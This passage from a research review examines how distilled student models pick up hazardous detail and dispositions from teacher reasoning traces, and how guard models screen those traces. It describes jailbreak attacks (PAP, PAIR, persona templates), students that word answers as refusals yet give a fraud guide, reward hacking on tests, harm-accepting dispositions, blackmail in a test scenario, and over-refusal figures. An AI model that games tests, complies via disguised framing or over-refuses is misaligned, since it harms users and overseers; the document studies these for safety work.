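In the experiments described so far, the students saw the same facts many times. Ma and colleagues used 70% of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems. About 520 of the resulting traces contained the equation, and the students went through the data four times, so they saw the equation roughly 2,100 times. In Tang and Yang's chains, an average of 2.8 of the seven calculations used a withheld table. With 20,000 chains, four lookups per calculation and three passes through the data, each of the 500 withheld entries appeared about 1,300 times.

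| Experiment | What the student had to learn | Times it met each fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | One arbitrary equation | About 2,100 | Detected in at least 99% of trials, with twenty prompts |
| Tang and Yang, teacher's chains | 500 random table entries | About 1,300 | 54% and 93% of four-digit answers correct |
| Tang and Yang, questions and answers | 809 facts from 2026 | Perhaps 3 | 84.55% correct, up from 11.25% |

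The amount of repetition in the first two rows was enough for recall. Neither study reports how recall changes with the number of repetitions, so they don't show the minimum needed.

The last row is the most worrying for a developer. Tang and Yang collected 809 questions and answers about things that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on all of them and then tested it on the same questions. They don't state how many passes through the data they used for this model, but their general settings for training a teacher specify three. If they used three here, three exposures were enough for the model to learn most of the facts. Reusing the training questions made the test easier, because a model could do well by completing memorised pairs. A news item is also probably easier to store than a random digit, because the model's earlier training data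 already covered many of the people and places involved.

Counts like these are hard to compare across different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Tang and Yang trained students on the teacher's chains at a rate about 33 times lower than the one they used to train the teachers. A thousand exposures at the lower rate might have no more effect than a few dozen at the higher one.

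With DeepSeek's recipe, a fact that appears once in a single trace would get two or three exposures, one per pass through the data. It would get a few more if the teacher repeats itself, as reasoning models often do. There is little evidence that a student learns a fact from so few exposures. But a fact could come up far more often in a set of safety examples built from harmful prompts. If fifty prompts are differently disguised requests about the same substance, the teacher may work out the same quantity in most of its traces. With two mentions per trace and three passes, that is about 300 exposures. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much the prompts overlap, which a developer can check before training.

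### Full traces compared with summaries and bare answers

Several experiments show that a student gets much more from full traces than from anything shorter. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) has a section on why protecting exact reasoning traces matters for cyber safety. The company trained students on coding and defensive security work. After fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, students trained on the exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. O'Shei doesn't give the size of the difference.

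A summary keeps the teacher's main conclusions but leaves out most of the intermediate steps and failed attempts, along with small details such as the exact form of a command. Any of these could explain the advantage of full traces, and O'Shei's account doesn't separate them. In cybersecurity, skill and factual knowledge overlap, since part of knowing how to break into a system is remembering which commands to use. A student that gets better at security work by training on exact traces may be more dangerous even if it can't recite anything from them.

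Ma and colleagues went further and, in one condition, removed the traces altogether. They trained three students on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, using the teacher's original traces, only the final answers, or traces that another model had reworded in dense technical jargon. The rewording was the paper's method for making copied traces useless.

| Test | Student | Original traces | Jargon traces | Answers only |
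|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The drop from 74.9% to 6.1% has very little to do with factual knowledge, because a grade-school word problem contains all the information needed to solve it. The student needs a way to work through the steps. A student trained only on answers also learns to answer at once, so it may stop writing out steps even if it could have got them right.

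The jargon traces support this reading. A language model rated them almost as coherent as the originals, yet students learned hardly more from them than from bare answers. The exact wording of a trace seems to matter a lot for passing on a skill. It mattered little for the planted equation, which was easier to detect after the traces were paraphrased. This suggests that skills and facts pass from teacher to student in different ways, and that a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

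### Students of nonsense traces

Two studies seem to point the opposite way, because their students did well with traces that made no sense. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. Each training trace listed the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to explore the maze. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the trace from a different one. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on types of maze that were not in the training data.

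Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried something similar with computer-generated word problems, for which a program can check every step of a trace. Some of the researchers had also worked on the maze study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They trained models on problems with up to 15 operations and then tested them on harder ones. A model that always answers zero gets about 15% right.

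| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Tokens shuffled in 10% of sentences | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| Tokens shuffled in 30% of sentences | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's trace | 81.7% | 17.4% |

So the content of the traces mattered less than expected on familiar problems but a great deal on hard ones. The 81.7% combines widely varying results. With swapped traces, the model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with fifteen.

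The experiments don't show that students mostly ignore what their training traces say, or that hazardous detail in a trace would do little harm. The prompt describes the whole maze, or states every quantity needed for the calculation, so a model can succeed without remembering any fact from training. Puduppully and colleagues also generated new problems throughout training, so the models had no particular trace to memorise. Neither study tested whether its models could recall anything from the traces.

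The swapped-trace models did learn from their traces. When Puduppully and colleagues gave them a new problem, the models wrote traces about quantities from some other problem, as in their training examples. They learned to produce this content even though it didn't help them find the answer, because the loss rewards a student for predicting the trace whether or not the trace is useful.

Tang and Yang show the separation between skills and facts more directly. Besides the teacher that knew extra tables, they trained one that could handle branching calculations, where a model has to set one result aside while it works out another. They used the forward loss with Qwen3-4B and let the student write the text. The fact teacher's student scored 54.1% on the new tables and 0.5% on unfamiliar branching calculations, while the skill teacher's student scored 0.1% and 76.4%. The two kinds of training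 also changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. In Qwen3-4B, learning facts changed mainly the last layers, while learning the skill changed mostly the early and middle ones. A student could therefore learn the facts in a set of traces without gaining any skill from them.

### What the student already knew

The students that DeepSeek released are poor evidence of whether a student learns technical detail from reasoning traces. All six started from Qwen or Llama models that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. If one of them can describe a hazardous procedure, it may have learned it from DeepSeek-R1's traces or from a web page in that earlier training data.

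*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) explains that pretraining usually teaches a model about the world, while post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem. On that view, distillation would mostly change what a student will and can do with knowledge it already has. This distinction can't be absolute, since Tang and Yang's models learned hundreds of new facts in fine-tuning. But Yong and Bach's study supports it. Their models began answering most harmful requests after training on harmless material, so the harmful content in those answers must have come mainly from earlier training.

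A distilled student could also work out a detail that neither its traces nor its pretraining stated, because it now reasons at length. Any hazardous detail it gives could therefore come from the traces, from pretraining, or from its own reasoning, and simply comparing its answers with those of the original Qwen or Llama model doesn't show which. The original might not give the detail because it never learned it, refuses to answer, or reasons poorly. It would help to measure how much probability each model assigns to the true detail compared with plausible false ones, since a refusal can't hide that. An investigator would also need the training records to check whether the detail appears in them.

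Knowledge may even reach a student through text that doesn't contain it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, then trained students on the teachers' responses to unrelated, everyday instructions. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.25% to 31.06%. It rose to 29.42% when the training text was only sequences of numbers.

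A check on one student, Qwen3-0.6B, used a teacher that had never trained on the GPQA questions. The student's score stayed at 26.26% after training on that teacher's responses to the everyday instructions, compared with 31.31% after training on responses from the GPQA-trained teacher. These gains are small and start close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The version of GPQA used has 198 questions, so the five-point difference is ten questions. On ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, the difference for the same student was eight points, but the two Gemma students hardly improved.

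It isn't clear whether these students learned particular facts or just got better at this type of question in general. Each student also came from the same model family as its teacher, and earlier work on hidden transfer through number sequences found that such transfer depends on a shared base model. Still, if the effect is real, cutting every hazardous passage out of a trace might not remove everything the teacher could pass on, and any experiment on hazardous detail has to allow for that.

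### An experiment that would settle the question

The facts should be invented, so that no student can know them beforehand and learning them is harmless. For example, a researcher could make up several thousand secret bakery recipes, each with a random oven temperature, baking time and weight of flour. Random values would stop a model from using one recipe to guess another, as they do in Tang and Yang's tables.

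The researcher then fine-tunes four copies of the same base model. All four training sets use the same prompts, each asking for a secret recipe.

| Training set | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed refusal | Works out the full recipe | Refuses |
| Cut refusal | Same trace without the recipe | Refuses |
| Refusal alone | None | Refuses |
| Full answer | Works out the full recipe | Gives the recipe |

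The most important comparison is between the detailed and cut refusals. These sets have the same prompts, the same answers and nearly the same traces, so a difference in recall must come from the recipes in the traces. The researcher should replace each recipe with harmless text of the same length instead of deleting it. Both sets should come from the same teacher, so that anything the teacher passes on through unrelated wording affects them equally.

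Comparing the cut refusals with the refusals alone would show the effect of the rest of the trace, such as whether it makes the student more willing to discuss recipes at all. The full-answer set roughly indicates the most a student could learn from these prompts. Each of its records contains the recipe twice, so the researcher would need to use half as many records per recipe for a fair comparison with the detailed refusals.

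The number of exposures to each recipe should vary too, since that is the biggest gap in the existing evidence. Some recipes could appear in a single trace, others in 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300. One student can cover the whole range, because each recipe is a separate fact. These records should be mixed into a much larger number of ordinary mathematics and coding records, as they would be in a real training set.

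Testing needs some care because three of the four students have learned to refuse exactly these requests. Asking for the recipe and reading the final answer would miss anything that appears only in the trace, so the researcher should score the trace and the answer separately. It would also help to look at probabilities directly. Let *v* be the true value, say an oven temperature, and let $d_1, \dots, d_K$ be false values drawn at random in the same way. For a question *q* worded differently from anything in training, the margin is

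$$M = \log p_\theta(v \mid q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(d_k \mid q)$$

If the student has learned nothing about the recipes, its margin in favor of the true temperature should average zero across many of them. A positive average would mean that the student has learned something about them, even if it always refuses to answer questions about them.

A four-option multiple-choice test would be easier to interpret if it has enough questions. With 400 recipes at each exposure level, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 2.2 points, so the researcher could reliably detect a gap of about nine points between two students. With 198 questions, as in GPQA, the gap would have to be about 12 points.

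Based on the existing evidence, the detailed refusals would probably produce a clear positive margin for recipes that appear in a hundred or more traces. The result for recipes that appear in one to three traces is much harder to predict. If the margin for these rare recipes is zero, answer-only screening is safer than it looks for datasets in which hazardous topics rarely repeat. If the detailed refusals produce the same margin as the full answers but the student still refuses when asked, the student's weights contain the detail and only its refusal keeps users from getting it.

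The weakness of invented recipes is that a real hazardous detail could be easier to learn than an arbitrary baking time, because it connects to chemistry or biology the student has already partly learned. A second round could use harmless technical facts published after the student's pretraining ended, much as Tang and Yang did with their 2026 questions. Running this round on both a filtered and an unfiltered model would show whether missing background knowledge makes new detail harder to learn.

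The experiment would need little computing power. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they report that a single common data-centre chip, an A100 or H100, is enough to run any of their experiments.

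## What habits does the student learn from reasoning that ends in a refusal?

Training a student model on a teacher's refusals doesn't reliably teach it to refuse. What it learns depends heavily on how the reasoning reaches the refusal, and some of the reasoning that is most harmful to train on contains no hazardous detail.

A student that never saw the ginger loaf recipe in a trace could still learn a habit of looking for ways to fulfil requests it has already recognised as off limits. It would then be more likely to reveal whatever it learned in pretraining. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response, mostly measures a student's tendency to comply rather than its knowledge.

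### A thousand safe responses with little effect

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tried to make students safer by fine-tuning them on a teacher's safe responses. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and Huawei, put each of 200 harmful questions from HarmBench into 20 jailbreak templates to make 4,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 responded to these without any special instructions, and ReasoningShield, a guard model that checks the trace as well as the answer, picked out the safe responses. The researchers took 1,000 of the safe responses at random and added 100 harmless questions that look dangerous, with DeepSeek-R1's answers, so that the students wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

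They trained four students this way: three of DeepSeek's distilled models and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They then tested each student on 50 new harmful questions, asked in three ways. The first used the questions as written, and the second, PAP, reworded them to be persuasive. In the third, PAIR, a language model kept revising the prompt based on the student's replies.

The 7-billion-parameter student improved most on plainly worded requests, although every harmful prompt in its training set was disguised. Its attack success rate fell from 60% to 20% on the plain questions, from 64% to 40% with PAP, and from 66% to 54% with PAIR. The PAIR drop, from 33 questions to 27, is small enough to be chance. For Qwen3-14B, the PAIR rate went from 92% to 90%.

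### Five risky patterns

Zhang and colleagues examined the training traces and found five patterns that might explain the poor result. They used OpenAI's o3 to label the records for each pattern. The bakery examples below are invented.

| Pattern | What the record contains | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The model never notes that the request is harmful | The model treats the secret recipe as an ordinary baking problem |
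| Strong vacillation | The model notes the harm but considers helping anyway | "It's secret, but this is for a museum, so perhaps I can share it" |
| Weak vacillation | The model rules out the harmful part but considers going along with harmless parts of the prompt | "I can't share it, but I can still reply as the rogue baker" |
| Harmful additions | The trace includes details that would help with the request | "The secret is a night wrapped in cloth, but I shouldn't explain further" |
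| Reasoning-answer inconsistency | The trace and the answer reach different conclusions | The model decides to refuse, then gives the recipe |

Harmful additions are the closest of these to hazardous detail. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for an intrusion tool that antivirus software won't detect. DeepSeek-R1 lists several general ways to avoid detection, then decides that a step-by-step guide could be misused. Under its instructions, o3 had to apply the label for a single helpful sentence, even one inside a warning or a piece of fiction. The instructions also covered techniques described only in the abstract, so the label is broader than hazardous detail.

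Weak vacillation doesn't have to involve any technical information. In the paper's example, a jailbreak prompt asks for two replies to a question about hiring a killer, one from an ordinary assistant and one from an unhinged hacker. The model decides it can't give real instructions in either voice, but keeps working out how to stay in character as the hacker.

### Removing the patterns

After ReasoningShield filtered the responses, most of the patterns were much rarer, but weak vacillation had risen from 33% to 66%. If these are shares of all records, a record with weak vacillation was about four times as likely to pass the filter as one without it. This is to be expected from a filter that screens for harmful content, because such a record contains an explicit decision not to provide any.

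Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter student on three sets of 250 records. With records that had passed ReasoningShield, the attack success rate was 45%. Removing records with any pattern other than weak vacillation, including harmful additions, did not lower the rate. When the researchers also removed records with weak vacillation, it fell to 21%.

This doesn't show that harmful additions are safe to train on. The attack success rate counts harmful responses, so it doesn't measure whether the student memorised a detail from a trace. ReasoningShield had also removed many of the harmful additions, so fewer were left to affect the result. The evidence against weak vacillation is stronger, but it comes from a single student, and the researchers never removed that pattern alone. Its effect might be smaller when the other patterns are still present.

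A screen could detect weak vacillation, since o3 found it by reading the text, but only if the screen were designed to check for it. Dropping every record with any of the five patterns would also have left only 6.6% of the distilled data. If that is a share of the original 4,000 responses, about 264 would remain, which may be why each set in this comparison had only 250.

### Similar requests with different reasoning

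Because filtering wasted so much data, the researchers changed how the teacher wrote its traces. They first used a prompt from an earlier project, RealSafe, to instruct DeepSeek-R1 to watch for risks as it reasoned and to refuse clearly. In their own improved prompt, they added instructions to keep harmful information out of the reasoning, to refuse at once without looking for other ways to help, and to ignore fictional framing. The answer had to begin with "Sorry" whenever the reasoning called for a refusal.

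GPT-4o wrote the responses for two more sets. It reasoned briefly in one, and in the other it checked each request against a template of eight harm categories. In the last set, each response was an empty trace followed by a stock apology.

This table gives averages across the four students, calculated from the published results. Over-refusal is the share of 150 harmless questions that a student refused. The reasoning score is the average of a student's scores on two mathematics tests and a programming test.

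| Training traces | Attack success, all three tests | Attack success, PAIR only | Over-refusal | Reasoning score | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8 | n/a |
| DeepSeek-R1, default | 40.8% | 63.0% | 1.8% | 64.0 | 566 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RealSafe prompt | 11.5% | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1 | 435 |
| DeepSeek-R1, improved prompt | 5.7% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7 | 397 |
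| GPT-4o, short | 6.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 63.7 | 155 |
| GPT-4o, template | 4.2% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 64.1 | 176 |
| Empty | 31.5% | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 | 17 |

The PAIR attack's success rate fell from 63% with DeepSeek-R1's default traces to 13% with traces from the improved prompt. Short and template traces did about as well with less than half the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra text in longer traces covered questions such as whether the user was just curious, which rarely changed the verdict.

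The main drawback of this for the students was over-refusal. It was far worse without the 100 harmless questions, reaching as much as 54.7% in the 7-billion-parameter student. Average reasoning scores changed little, except with empty traces, but some students lost ability. For example, the improved prompt lowered the Llama student's score from 47.2 to 41.9.

Training a student on refusals with empty reasoning traces can work poorly. It left the 7-billion-parameter student's average attack success rate at 63.3%, the same as before training. The student skipped its reasoning when it recognised a request as harmful, but when it missed the harm it could still write an ordinary trace and comply. Qwen3-14B became very hard to attack, with an average success rate of 1.3%, but its programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

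The wording of the final answers also varied between the sets, and GPT-4o wrote two of them, so the traces may not account for all the differences. But the improved prompt also helped when another teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the records, cutting the 7-billion-parameter student's average attack success rate from 30% to 14.7%.

Even a student trained on the improved traces could learn to word an answer like a refusal without withholding the harmful content. In one failure, the student's trace ended with a decision to refuse and its answer opened with an apology, but the answer then gave a guide to fraud and theft.

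### How a clean record can teach a bad habit

A content filter checks whether a record contains anything harmful, but the records that pass still teach the student to reason about how far to go along with a persona or a story. In those records the teacher stopped before producing anything harmful, but a smaller student may reason the same way and fail to stop.

Suppose a student considers the framing in 30% of disguised requests, complies with half of those, and refuses all other requests. It then complies with 15% of disguised requests overall. If training raises the 30% to 90% and lowers the chance that the student complies after considering the framing from 50% to 25%, the student complies with 22.5% of disguised requests, even though every training record ended in a refusal.

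Filtering can add its own bias. If this kind of hesitation sometimes led the teacher to comply, the filter removed those records and kept the ones that ended in a refusal. The student then sees a risky way of reasoning only when it turned out well.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout describe a close parallel from programming. They studied reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, in this case by writing code to pass particular tests without solving the general problem. They generated responses from GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that encouraged hacking and kept only those whose final code was not a hack. After training on these responses without that prompt, the model hacked more often.

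*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used a training set of only 146 records, so the researchers could check many of them by hand, and they removed two or three hacks that their automated judge had missed. Half of the traces mention a test case, and 32% include a stated intention to pass the tests. Screening the traces could have caught these statements, which checking only the final code would miss. The researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, so it isn't certain that the traces caused the extra hacking.

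The effect also depended on the student's existing habits. The same records increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both hacked often before this training. A model that already considers hacking has little to learn from traces that include such reasoning, and may learn more from the honest code at the end. Similarly, safety training on hesitant refusals could make a student that usually complies safer but make one that already refuses firmly less safe.

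### Borderline refusals without a trace

Some students that started out fairly safe became less safe after training on a teacher's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on the answers, without traces, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts.

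Another language model, used as a judge, classed 57.2% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases. A boundary answer is technically safe but close to harmful material, as when the model discusses controversial history or works through an unsafe roleplay. The researchers then repeated the training without the boundary answers.

| Student | Jailbreak success before training | After training on all answers | After training without boundary answers |
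|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small rise was not statistically significant, but the other two rises were. Without the boundary answers, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, while Gemma remained less safe.

The smaller set also meant less training, which might have done less general damage to the students. That probably isn't the main explanation, because Llama and Qwen lost about as much accuracy on grade-school mathematics with the smaller set as with the full one.

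Boundary answers resemble weak vacillation because in both, the teacher engages with a risky prompt without giving harmful help. Here the pattern was in the final answers, so a student can learn the habit without training on any traces. An answer-only screen would cover all the relevant text, but it would pass these records if it checked only for harmful content.

### Habits from unrelated questions

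A teacher can also pass on a disposition through records that contain no refusals. One example is motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it already favours. The teacher in Koghuashvili (2026), *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to prefer gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Students from three model families, trained on its reasoning and answers, also learned to rationalise breaking a rule.

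One training set contained only dilemmas in which the gamble and the guaranteed option were both allowed, and the habit could transfer even from this data. A screen for rule-breaking would catch nothing there, because no answer could break a rule. Someone who compared many records might notice that the teacher kept choosing gambles, but each choice would look acceptable by itself.

The training records in *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) were even less like the material safety filters are designed to catch. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when that helped it reach a goal, and another copy to avoid such risks. Both copies answered ordinary science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning, and only correct responses were kept. Student models from other families or generations were then trained on the responses from one copy or the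 other.

The researchers tested the students on workplace scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher took the safer option 59% of the time, compared with 31% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

Much of this difference came from a small number of ordinary words, such as "how", "rather" and "outcome", which a person or guard model would have no reason to flag. They appeared at the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens after the same text. Leaving those positions out of the training loss narrowed the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 points to 19.6, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions barely narrowed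 the gap for Qwen and did not narrow it for Granite.

Having another model paraphrase the responses did not eliminate the difference. Later safety training with pairs of better and worse responses made the students more careful overall but did not eliminate it either. After that training, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the safer option 39% of the time, compared with 52% for a student of the original Qwen3-32B.

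Tang and Yen gave their teachers these dispositions on purpose, and the effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model. On HarmBench and a similar test, which use direct harmful requests, the harm-accepting teacher's students were not reliably more compliant than the others. The study is therefore good evidence that some dispositions pass from teacher to student through clean data, but weak evidence that a willingness to answer dangerous questions does.

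Removing the records that seem responsible for a trait often fails as well. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not.

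Refusal seems easier to control through the training data than most other behaviours. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 25,000 records. They then removed the 10% or 25% of records that seemed most responsible for a given behaviour and fine-tuned the model again. This reduced refusals, but for most behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue, it generally worked no better than removing records at random. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the other behaviours to some degree, but did not increase refusals.

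The test measured how often the model refused, not how well it withstood attacks. But its result fits the finding that removing weak vacillation made a student much safer. If students learn to refuse mainly from records of refusals, a developer can change that habit by rewriting those records. If they learn it from a disposition spread across the teacher's mathematics and science answers, the developer has no such set of records to fix, and switching to a different teacher may work better.

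## What does screening whole traces catch that screening final answers misses?

Screening whole traces can catch hazardous detail that appears only in the reasoning, whether the final answer is a refusal or a helpful reply to a harmless question. Even a perfect classifier would miss this detail if it screened only final answers. But guard models usually make more mistakes on traces than on answers, and hazardous traces are probably rare in an ordinary training set, so even a fairly good guard may discard far more clean records than hazardous ones.

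### Checking the prompt, the answer or the trace

| Text checked | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Requests about something plainly dangerous | Hazardous traces on innocent questions | Good refusals lost along with bad traces |
| Final answer | Answers that give harmful help | Hazardous detail that appears only in the trace | Little computing |
| Trace | Hazardous detail in the reasoning | Harmful answers that follow a clean trace | More text to read and more false alarms |

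Checking prompts takes the least compute, because a developer can do it before the teacher generates anything. But a prompt filter can't separate records that share a prompt. It would have to keep or drop both bakery refusals, even though only one has the recipe in its trace.

Screening only final answers takes almost as little compute, since a refusal may be only 30 tokens long. It works well when the teacher model complied with the request, but it misses records where the trace contains hazardous detail and the answer is safe. In Zhou and colleagues' test, these made up at least 43% of DeepSeek-R1's safe answers to disguised requests.

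Filters that check only whether the final answer is correct also miss problems in the reasoning. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), some teacher models were given the correct answer to a mathematics problem before they wrote their reasoning. Their traces passed a filter for correct answers, but student models trained on them scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test than students whose teachers had not been given the answers. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it.

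Screening the trace doesn't replace screening the answer, because a model can write a safe trace and then a harmful answer. Some guards check the question, reasoning and answer together. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) does this for models that take images as well as text.

Screening whole traces can take much less computing than training on them. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Running an 8-billion-parameter guard model once over a dataset would therefore take about 4% of the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter student on it for two passes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, screening would take almost as much computing as training.

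### How to read a guard's score

A false negative is an unsafe text that the guard labels safe, and a false positive is a safe text that it labels unsafe. Let *TP* be the number of unsafe texts that the guard flags correctly, *FP* the number of false positives and *FN* the number of false negatives. Most studies combine them in a score called F1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

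Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that the guard flags.

F1 depends on the share of test texts that are unsafe. If half the texts are unsafe, a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. An F1 in the sixties can therefore be a poor result.

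### Guards built for answers

In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six existing guards on both answers and traces. (A different team wrote *Chain of Risk*.) They collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models. Three safety experts labelled the texts, about half of which were unsafe. The table gives F1 on answers and then on traces for three of the guards.

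| Guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 45.3 → 23.0 | 34.9 → 18.9 | 44.7 → 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 → 21.4 | 65.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 → 3.5 | 43.6 → 37.1 | 57.9 → 52.3 |

All six guards did worse on the traces of all three models, though LlamaGuard-3 dropped only 0.2 points on Gemini's traces. LlamaGuard-4 had an F1 of 29.3% on Grok-3's traces, so unless more than half of the traces it flagged were safe, it found at most about 21% of the unsafe ones.

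The guards missed most of Claude's unsafe traces even when the traces were short. Claude's traces averaged 228 tokens, and among those of 128 tokens or fewer, the guards found only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. A few dangerous sentences are easy to miss among thousands of harmless tokens, but length doesn't explain these misses. Li and colleagues read some of these traces and found that Claude had presented harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping information that someone could misuse. Guards that miss unsafe content framed as education may also miss hazardous detail, which often reads like a textbook.

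### ReasoningShield

Li and colleagues then built ReasoningShield, the guard that Zhang and colleagues used to select safe responses, specifically for traces. It comes in versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters and sorts traces into three levels:

- **Safe (0):** the trace deals with a harmless request, rejects a harmful one or is irrelevant.
- **Potentially harmful (0.5):** the trace gives partial or conceptual information about a harmful method, without the details needed to carry it out.
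- **Harmful (1):** the trace gives specific instructions or other details that someone could act on.

The top level is the closest match for hazardous detail, although it also covers subjects such as fraud and harassment. The trace about breaking into an organisation's network only listed general approaches, so it would probably belong in the middle level.

Three larger language models labelled 7,000 traces for training. Each model identified the intent of the request, went through the trace sentence by sentence, and then chose a level for the whole trace. Human experts decided cases where all three models disagreed. Labels produced this way matched the experts' labels 92.3% of the time on the traces and answers from the earlier test.

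The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning on about 4,000 traces on which the three models agreed, which taught the guard to write an analysis and a verdict. The second stage used direct preference optimisation on the other 3,000 or so traces, which were harder. Each of these came with a correct analysis and an incorrect one, and training made the correct one more probable relative to the other. With both stages, the smaller version reached an F1 of 86.3%, compared with 76.8% for supervised fine-tuning alone on the same amount of data.

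The test set had 2,200 traces with human labels. For these scores, the two harmful levels both count as unsafe.

| Guard | Open models' traces | Commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, LlamaGuard-3 instructions | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, ReasoningShield instructions | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ReasoningShield instructions | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |

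The 91.8% figure is for traces from the same four open models that generated the training traces. A developer using a different teacher model should expect a figure closer to the 81.4% for commercial models.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the instructions. GPT-4o gained 12 to 15 points without any training when given ReasoningShield's instructions instead of LlamaGuard-3's. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-72B, removing the step-by-step analysis from those instructions cut accuracy from 89.4% to 67.5%.

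Writing out an analysis is slow, though. In Li and colleagues' speed test, ReasoningShield-3B handled 0.17 records a second, while LlamaGuard-3, which gives only a short verdict, handled 5.41. At those speeds, a dataset with as many records as DeepSeek's would take one copy of ReasoningShield-3B about 55 days and one copy of LlamaGuard-3 about 41 hours. Both times would fall with faster software and rise with longer traces.

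It may be possible to train a guard to skip the written analysis. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that guards that classify a text in a single pass match or beat guards that reason first, and argues that a guard's reasoning can't add information because it is derived entirely from the text being judged. The result with Qwen2.5-72B doesn't contradict this, since that model wasn't trained as a guard and may have needed the written steps to apply unfamiliar rules. It is less clear whether a single-pass guard would do as well on long traces.

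### The TRACE results

*TRACE*, published in August 2026, tests more guards and scores them on prompts, traces and answers from the same records. Its 1,993 prompts, in English and Chinese, include harmful requests disguised in various ways and ordinary questions from real conversations. The responses came from Qwen3-8B, a small Gemma 4 model, and a copy of each edited to suppress refusals, which gave 5,000 usable records. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote and quoted evidence for their labels. People reviewed the cases where no quotation matched the text.

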